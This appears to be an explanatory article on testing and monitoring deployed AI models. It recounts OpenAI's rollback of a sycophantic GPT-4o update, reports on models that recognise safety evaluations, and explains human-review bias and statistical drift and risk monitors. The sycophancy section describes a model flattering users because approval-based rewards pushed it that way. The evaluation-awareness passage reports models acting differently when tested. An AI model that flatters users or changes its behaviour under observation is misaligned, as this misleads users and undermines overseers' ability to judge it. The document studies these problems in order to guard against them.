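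OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April version combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

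Before launch, offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly made sycophancy part of this hands-on testing, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, had not become part of the release process either.

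OpenAI therefore had to weigh good figures against a vague warning from its testers. It relied on the figures and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

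A slower staged release would have exposed fewer people in those days, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, since a small group had already tried the update and liked it. One failure can't establish how much weight testers' unease deserves. A company would also have to count the versions that made testers uneasy but caused no trouble. A sycophancy test that could block the release would have been a more dependable safeguard, because nobody would have had to argue against good results on the basis of a feeling.

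### Approval as both reward and test

OpenAI's A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this fault. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, and the update had just added thumbs ratings to the reward. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, such a reward makes the model more agreeable, which then improves its ratings in the A/B test. This is over-optimisation of a proxy, and the release test used much the same proxy. A larger sample would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers deserved it.

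The overlap was not complete, because people might eventually use a flattering chatbot less, but the drop in usage would probably take longer to appear than a short trial lasts. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement on the episode, saying it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A more independent test would measure sycophancy directly. For example, a tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and measure how much the model's verdict changes. The team could set the largest change it would accept, and user approval would not affect whether a version passed.

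On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes to have volunteers try a version in an "alpha" phase before launch. It would explain known limitations even for small updates.

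AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, by December 2026, OpenAI had listed four ways of checking how its models behave: static tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and auditing agents, which are AI systems that search for misbehaviour. The list covers much more than a single round of tests before launch, but it does not specify which results, if any, would stop a release. A published pass mark for sycophancy, or a launch that OpenAI postponed because a version failed to reach one, would be better evidence that the company has kept its promise.

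Behaviour tests also lose value if models recognise them and act differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Anthropic's audit of the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

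### How well people approve

The people who launched the GPT-4o update approved it despite having a correct warning. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary information, helps explain when reviewers catch errors. The experiments below studied people who check individual outputs. Managers who approve releases have a different task, so the results apply to them only by analogy, with a favourable test report in place of the system's advice.

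How well human reviewers catch errors depends largely on how visible the errors are. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors. Reviewers caught 82% of typing errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. A second reviewer with the same success rate would raise this last figure to 52% if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but people who see the same wrong suggestion may well miss the same error.

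The experiment also tested several ways of influencing reviewers. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them reject fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but also more correct ones, so overall accuracy changed little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, though at £0.75 it was small. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants surveyed a week earlier, those with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures.

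Professional experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

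Training in using AI did not prevent the effect either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The control group received unaltered advice and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group scored 73.3% after researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

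Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where an analysis could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the cases that matter for a reviewer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

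In the experiment most relevant to the lender, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias, but not bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A lender that releases a biased version should therefore not count on its loan officers to correct the results.

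In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green argues that such rules can do harm by making a faulty system look safe, and proposes that an agency should first produce evidence that its form of oversight works. A lender could test its own release approval process in this way by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault and recording whether the approver holds it.

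*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on two changes to the review that can help. People rely less on bad advice if they have to reach their own decision before seeing the advice. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it.

A third approach is to show reviewers how reliable the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, one group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The group saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The ratings for each case came from three other language models, so they would mislead reviewers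 wherever those models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

The lender can build these findings into its sign-off. Its expert testers can write down a verdict before they see the test scores, so that they don't dismiss a doubt because the scores are good. Holding back a version should take no more paperwork than approving it, given how extra work affected the reviewers of emissions figures. The approver should see individual cases as well as averages. In the shared test of 1,170 cases, the two versions give different answers on about 70, of which the new one gets about 47 wrong and 23 right. An approver can read all 70 in an afternoon and check whether the 47 have something in common.

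## Watching the inputs for drift

Once the lender's new version is in service, applications arrive every day, but their labels take a year. A drift monitor can run before the labels arrive because it compares recent inputs, or the model's scores for them, with those from an earlier period. It raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount.

### Kinds of drift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers gives the probability of every combination of the two. There are two ways to break it into factors:

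- P(inputs and answer) = P(inputs) × P(answer, given the inputs)
- P(inputs and answer) = P(answer) × P(inputs, given the answer)

In the position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define three kinds of drift according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
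|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift (covariate shift) | P(inputs) | P(answer, given the inputs) | A hospital's patients become older on average |
| Label shift | P(answer) | P(inputs, given the answer) | Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms |
| Concept drift | P(answer, given the inputs) | P(inputs) | New medical guidelines change how similar patients fare |

Label shift can make a model inaccurate even when the illness it predicts still causes the same symptoms. Suppose 60% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 24% chance of having it. If 20% have flu, the chance is 60%, so a model that learned the first figure is now badly wrong. A monitor could detect this change because the share of patients with a fever rises from 12.5% to 20%. Comparing inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, because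 the distribution of inputs stays the same.

Recorded inputs can also change when the people they describe have not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening history and enters zeros, which doesn't change their risk of leaving. The input data look alike in both cases, but the first may call for a new model and the second for a repair to the data pipeline.

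### The population stability index

Banks most often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band with the share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) to Lewis, who proposed them in 1994. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and with a higher value a bank may have to rebuild the model.

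In the lender's recession, the shares of applicants in the low-, medium- and high-risk bands move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-risk band contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022, the medium-risk band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041. The total of 0.063 is below the warning line, yet the expected default rate among applicants rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. Other changes in the shares show how loosely the total is connected to the expected default rate.

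| Low, medium and high-risk shares | PSI | Expected default rate among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (reference) | 0 | 4.9% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.063 | 5.9% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.088 | 3.9% |
| 64%, 10%, 26% | 0.270 | 4.9% |

PSI is higher when a tenth of applicants move from the high-risk band to the low-risk band than when a tenth move the other way. If most of the medium-risk band moves into the bands on either side, PSI passes the threshold for rebuilding the model while expected defaults stay the same. Large drift is also harmless when it affects something unrelated to repayment. If the share of applicants who use the lender's phone app rises from 20% to 60%, PSI for that field is 0.72, but the applicants may be just as creditworthy as before.

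In an example from *Probability of Default* (Folpmers, 2021), loans in a ten-grade system moved towards the riskier grades, but the population stability index (PSI) was only 0.0435. The fall in the two safest grades added more to the PSI than the growth of the risky sixth and seventh grades, although moves between risky grades matter more to a bank's losses.

The harm from a shift also depends on how the lender uses the scores. If it refuses applicants in the high-risk band, the default rate among its borrowers rises only from 3.1% to 3.3%. Most of the harm is then lost business, because the lender makes 7,000 loans per 10,000 applicants instead of 8,000.

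Fixed thresholds don't adjust for sample size. When nothing has changed, PSI averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bands and 50 borrowers that is 0.18, which is above the warning line. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case with equal bands and an unchanged population, and PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. They also found that a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1, almost never produced a value of 0.25 in samples of 500. This is less of a fault than they suggest, because a large sample should give a value close to 0.1. For the lender, with three bands and 10,000 applicants, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.0002. The value of 0.063 therefore reflects a real change, even though it counts as no change under the customary threshold.

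Potgieter and colleagues propose that banks first state how far any band's share may move, and then test whether the population has moved further. If no share has moved by more than this tolerance, the expected default rate has changed by at most the tolerance times the sum of the bands' default rates. For the lender, a tolerance of 5 percentage points gives an upper bound of 0.05 × 19%, or 0.95 points. The actual maximum is 0.5 points, because one band can grow only if another shrinks. A lender can therefore choose a tolerance based on the rise in defaults it could accept, provided the default rate within each band has not changed. The paper's recommended tolerance is less useful for this purpose because it depends on sampling error, and so shrinks as the portfolio grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bands, it is only about 15 borrowers per band of 500.

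PSI also needs some cases in every band. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the index becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period but not the other, so a team has to merge rare categories or check them separately.

### Tests for one input or many

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits a single numerical input, such as income, and needs no bands. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

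KS = largest value, over all v, of |share of old cases at or below v − share of new cases at or below v|

Suppose 40% of last year's applicants earned 30,000 or less, 48% of this month's do, and the gap between the two groups is no larger at any other income. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest such gap, in this case 0.08. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, a gap above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level, so the test raises an alarm. With 500 in each, the threshold rises to about 0.086, so the same gap doesn't trigger one.

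A team that tests each input separately can miss a change in how they combine. Incomes and debts might each have the same distribution as before, although the largest debts now belong to the people with the lowest incomes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a similarity score, or kernel, that is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity between pairs of old cases + average similarity between pairs of new cases − 2 × average similarity between an old and a new case

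If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the statistic is 0.12. If the two samples come from the same population, the statistic is zero on average. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the team pools the old and new cases, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the statistic.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, around 200 million similarities for two samples of 10,000. The test also becomes less sensitive when each case has very many inputs, as an image does. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore compares ways of condensing images before testing them. The best method overall used the outputs of a classifier already trained on the old data. This method can miss changes in the images that leave those outputs the same.

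A team can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the steps. The team marks old cases 0 and new cases 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. By the paper's power formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 53%, the test detects the change 60% of the time with 1,000 held-out cases and 91% of the time with 2,500.

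The classifier also helps the team diagnose drift, because they can see which inputs it relied on and which cases it was most confident were new. The evidence on its sensitivity is mixed. It matched or beat the other tests when Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it to distinguish research papers from different fields. But Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detected differences less often than standard tests that compare several variables at once. One reason is that accuracy measures only whether each guess was right, not how close it was.

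### Choosing the periods to compare

A monitor that compares each month with the one before can miss slow drift. If the lender's high-risk share gains one point a month from the low-risk share, it reaches 30% after ten months, but PSI between consecutive months never exceeds 0.001. Comparing each month with a fixed reference, such as the data used for the release test, reveals the accumulated change. The reference should come from a period when the model is known to have worked acceptably. If Christmas brings different borrowers, a fixed reference will also cause alarms every December, so the lender may want a second comparison with the same month a year earlier.

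A longer window of recent data contains more cases but delays the alarm and dilutes brief changes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used a rolling 14-day window, close to their patients' average hospital stay. They found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but the rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

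*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested how sample size affects drift detection by adding extra male patients to sets of chest X-rays. With 4,000 images in each sample, the detector found the change once the extra men made up 40% of the new sample. With 500 images, it missed the change even at 50%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

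### False alarms across many inputs

Suppose the lender tests 50 independent inputs for drift every day at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and the lender would get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. If the inputs are related, as income and loan size are, false alarms tend to cluster on fewer days, but the average is still 2.5.

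The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each input is tested at the 0.1% level. The chance of a false alarm on a given day falls to just under 5%, which means false alarms on about 18 days a year. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. A change that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is now detected 31% of the time. To get back to 80%, the lender needs about 2.2 times as many cases, and so a longer window. Rabanser and colleagues call the correction conservative, but it works however the inputs are related, while less strict methods usually need assumptions about this.

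Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. When many inputs have changed, these methods detect more of the changes than Bonferroni does, but they allow some false alarms among the true ones. They improve less on Bonferroni when no input has changed, because every alarm is then false. The lender could also run a single test on the model's risk score. This avoids the correction and focuses on changes that affect decisions, but does not identify which input caused the change.

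### How well drift predicts lost accuracy

Leest and colleagues, citing earlier studies of practitioners, report that drift measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. Studies of clinical data help explain why.

Kore and colleagues studied a model that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. An MMD test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, barely changed. The researchers conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect drift, but the result also means that even obvious drift need not reduce measured performance. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and averaging over the 14 findings may have hidden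 changes in individual ones. The study also did not correct for multiple tests.

A model can also get worse for reasons that changes in its inputs do not explain. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The data covered 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,300 more false positives. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the decline.

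Their figures suggest a simpler cause, which is that the outcome became rarer. The model flags the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, and in both years it caught about 48% of those who later died or went to hospital. But the share of all veterans who did so fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Catching 48% of this smaller group would by itself lower the share of correct flags to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in that share. A monitor that tracked the 19 inputs would have raised an alarm at about the right time but pointed the team to the wrong explanation.

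In other cases, drift does signal harm. Subasri and colleagues used a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests caused detectable drift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. At two other hospitals, a switch to a more sensitive version of another blood test, troponin, caused no detectable drift. The researchers chose events they thought might be harmful, so the study does not show what proportion of drift alarms are worth acting on.

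Dolin and colleagues propose two separate hypothesis tests. The first checks whether the data have changed. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen for its clinical importance. For example, if baseline accuracy is 90% and the tolerance is 3 points, the alarm requires evidence that accuracy is now below 87%. The tolerance prevents a trivial but statistically significant change from counting as a failure, a risk that *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* also raises. But the performance test needs labels, and with few of them it can easily miss a serious decline, just as a small release test can. Many hospitals are far from running either test. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

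### Estimating the damage before labels arrive

A team can try to estimate how much a shift has hurt the model's performance by recreating the shift in older, labeled cases. If the population has changed, the team can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If the way the data is recorded has changed, the team can make the same change to the old data and run the model again.

Choosing the wrong method can produce a larger error than assuming that performance hasn't changed. Leest and colleagues tested this on the music service's data, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged users who do leave with the share of leavers the model flags. When users had become less active, reweighting estimated F1 to within 0.01 on average. When a simulated fault replaced half of the activity records with zeros, reweighting had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for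 assuming no change.

Their own method combines both steps, and they tested it on 15 real datasets with simulated faults. On peer-to-peer loans with missing data, it cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.7 percentage points to 1.5, although its estimate of F1 was slightly worse than assuming no change. These tests assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault, which may be the hardest part in practice.

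In a simulated 12-week deployment of the music service's model, the method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before. In week 6, a large failure in the user profile data did little damage, while a fault in how the system recorded payment types did more. So the size of a drift is also a poor guide to what a team should repair first.

### Where drift monitors help

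Drift monitors work best for detecting broken data feeds, which often cause large, sudden changes. If the lender's income data stop arriving and its software enters zeros, the share of applicants recorded as having no income will jump within a day. Direct checks, such as logging whether each lookup succeeded and how old the data are, work even better because they identify the fault as well as its effect.

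A team can also use an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels and which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a classifier scores as most likely to be new, and checking the model's answers on those. A hospital can do this within a week by having a radiologist read 100 unusual X-rays, but a lender has to wait to see who repays.

Drift can also make a routine sample of labelled cases misleading, as Kore and colleagues point out. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because its patients were once 90% men. If the mix reverses, the monthly check still gives an accuracy of about 91%, but the true figure is about 81%. Monitoring patients' sex would prompt the hospital to change its sample.

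Using drift alarms to retrain a model automatically is riskier. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found that prompt detection helped considerably when drift was severe, but that under mild drift the drawbacks of false alarms and excessive updates often outweighed the benefits. High model accuracy also doesn't prove that the drift detector is good. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that when a classifier was rebuilt after every alarm, higher accuracy could coincide with many false alarms.

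For early warning, the lender can monitor the average default rate that its model predicts for new applicants. Unlike PSI, this figure gives more weight to riskier bands and shows the direction of the change. With 1,000 applicants, chance typically moves the average by only about 0.12 points, so the lender would notice the recession's one-point rise long before any of the new loans had time to default. The prediction is accurate only if the bands' old default rates still hold, and the lender needs repayment results to check that.

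## Watching results when the right answers are late or missing

The lender has to wait for repayment results to find out whether people within a band have started to default more often, and it never gets results for the applicants it refused. A company that runs a chatbot can find out within minutes whether an answer was right, but only by paying someone to check it, so it checks very few answers.

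### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

False alarms build up over repeated tests just as they do across many inputs. If the lender tests each month's results separately at the 5% level for two years and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

If the lender instead adds each month's results to all the earlier ones, the tests overlap, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with random ones and zeros. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on the average, with a 10% chance of being wrong. When they fixed the sample size in advance, the bound was wrong in no more than 10% of runs. When they recalculated it as up to 1,000 results came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well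 above 10%.

A team can correct for this by dividing the allowed risk among the looks. If monitoring has no end date, each look has to get a smaller share than the last. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tested, the shares shrink with the square of the number of looks, so with a total risk of 5%, the 24th look gets about 0.005%. Such corrections ignore the overlap between looks (24 months of results include the first 23), so they make the monitor less sensitive than it needs to be.

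### Bounds that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, recalculated as results arrive, with a stated probability that all of them are correct. A team can therefore check the bounds after each new case and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm.

A company can build such a bound by placing imaginary bets. Suppose it wants to know whether its chatbot's error rate is above 15.9%. It starts with a pot of 1, then multiplies it by 1.258 after each wrong answer and by 0.951 after each right one. If the error rate is exactly 15.9%, the pot neither grows nor shrinks on average, because 0.159 × 1.258 + 0.841 × 0.951 ≈ 1. If the rate is lower, the pot tends to shrink. Either way, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a pot that reaches 20 at any time is evidence, at the 5% level, that the error rate is above 15.9%. The company can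 run the same kind of bet against every possible error rate. The lower bound is then the lowest rate whose pot has never reached 20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a rule for raising an alarm:

- Before release, calculate an upper bound on the model's average loss.
- Add a tolerance, the largest increase the team is willing to ignore.
- In service, recalculate a lower bound on the running average loss as labels arrive.
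- Raise the alarm when the lower bound passes the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose the company checked 1,000 answers before release and found that 10% were wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for losses between 0 and 1, gives a margin of √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)), or 3.9 percentage points, so the upper bound on the error rate before release is 13.9% at 95% confidence. With a tolerance of 2 points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeds 15.9%. If the live bound also has 95% confidence, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

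Hoeffding's formula is cautious because it ignores how much the losses vary. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that account for this variation were much tighter. For 100 errors in 1,000 answers, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 11.7%, which lowers the alarm line from 15.9% to 13.7%. The table shows roughly how many checked answers the company would need before an alarm if the error rate were too high from the start and the company chose the best stake for each case.

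| True error rate in service | Alarm line at 15.9% | Alarm line at 13.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,900 | 410 |
| 20% | 510 | 200 |
| 25% | 110 | 70 |

Large harms show up much faster than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives the same result for a related method. In practice the company doesn't know the true rate, so it can't choose the best stake and will need somewhat more answers.

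The rule works only for losses with an upper limit. Logarithmic loss has none, so the lender would monitor a different loss, such as the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome.

Unlike a drift monitor, this rule ignores changes that do no damage. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it images in which the digits were blurred, covered with a zigzag or moved. Only moving the digits consistently hurt the network, though to a person it looks like the least serious change. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did harm.

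The running average is also slow to reveal a new problem after a long good record. Suppose the chatbot has given 5,000 checked answers with 10% errors when its error rate jumps to 25%. Even the true running average won't pass 15.9% until about 3,200 more answers have been checked. A team can avoid this delay by starting a new test with each checked answer and raising the alarm when any test does, but the guarantee is then weaker. If each test has a false alarm risk of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, so a 5% risk guarantees an average of only 20 answers. To guarantee 10,000, each test must run at 0.01%, which means a pot has to reach 10,000 instead of 20. In this example, that takes about 340 answers after the jump, still far fewer than 3,200.

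The method works with labels that arrive late, but the delay adds to the time the test needs. Suppose the lender grants 800 loans a month and the default rate among its borrowers rises from 3.1% to 4.1%. Even with no tolerance and an exactly known starting rate, the test needs about 2,000 results, or two and a half months of loans. Since each result takes a year to arrive, the alarm comes after nearly 15 months. A better statistical test could shorten the two and a half months, but not the year's wait.

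### Letting a second model label most cases

For the chatbot, a second model can check far more answers than people can. The second model may be wrong, as judge models used in training often are, but a few human labels can correct for its average error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines this correction with Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule.

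At each step, the second model labels a large batch of cases. People label a small batch, and the second model labels that one too. The estimate is:

error rate = people's figure on the small batch + w × (second model's figure on the large batch − second model's figure on the small batch)

Suppose people find errors in 13 of 100 answers. The second model finds errors in only 9 of the same 100, and in 12% of another 1,500 answers. With the weight w set to 1, the estimated error rate is 13% + (12% − 9%) = 16%. The second model misses some errors, but it misses them in both batches, so the bias cancels out. Its higher error rate on the larger batch suggests that the 100 answers were easier than usual, so the estimate rises above 13%.

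The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, provided that both batches come from the same population. The second model affects only the precision. If its judgements follow the true ones closely, the estimate varies less, the lower bound is tighter and the alarm comes sooner. If they don't, the best weight to give them is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues set the weight from the previous 60 steps, because choosing it from the current step's data could bias the estimate. Using the second model also means that a single estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The bound has to allow for this wider range, so relying too much on a weak second model can delay the alarm.

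In the main experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The first monitored an image classifier while the researchers gradually added noise to the images. A larger network supplied the extra labels. The true running error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using true labels alone. A rival method that uses no labels raised no alarm during the run.

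The second experiment monitored a small language model that answered questions. From step 200, the researchers added questions that it could not answer correctly. The running error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when using true labels alone. The delay depended on which model did the labelling.

| Labelling model | Average step of the alarm | Steps after crossing the limit |
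|---|---|---|
| None (true labels only) | about 530 | about 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The strongest labelling model cut the delay by about a third, and the weakest by less than a tenth. With one true label per step, GPT-4.1 saved about 80 human labels but required 16 model judgements at every step, which is worthwhile if experts do the checking.

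Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false alarm risk of 25%, including 20 percentage points for the live bound. Many teams would find that too high. Cutting the live bound's risk from 20% to 4% would double the delay, according to the paper's approximate formula for a constant error rate.

The method works less well for the lender. A second model could predict from missed first payments which borrowers will default, but the true labels used to correct those predictions are a year old. If the relationship between missed first payments and default has changed since then, the correction is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

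### Monitoring with no labels at all

Some methods work without true labels after deployment, but they have to assume something about how the model fails. The label-free method that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own uses a proxy for the loss, such as the model's uncertainty. Without labels, nobody can check its assumption that the proxy marks good answers as bad no more often than it did before release, apart from an allowance for the bad answers it now misses.

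Another approach measures disagreement among models. If several models fit the training data equally well, they tend to agree on familiar cases and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where at least some of them must be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M, which has three stages:

- Train: the last layer of the model learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, so that the team can draw many slightly different versions of the model from it.
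- Calibrate: the team takes many small batches of held-out data. For each batch, it draws a set of versions, measures how often each one disagrees with the main model, and keeps the highest figure.
- Deploy: the team calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the calibration figures.

The researchers compared D3M with other methods on three datasets where models were known to get worse. Detectron, the method most similar to D3M, also uses disagreement. The table gives the share of batches in which each method raised an alarm.

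| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Newly collected everyday photos | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
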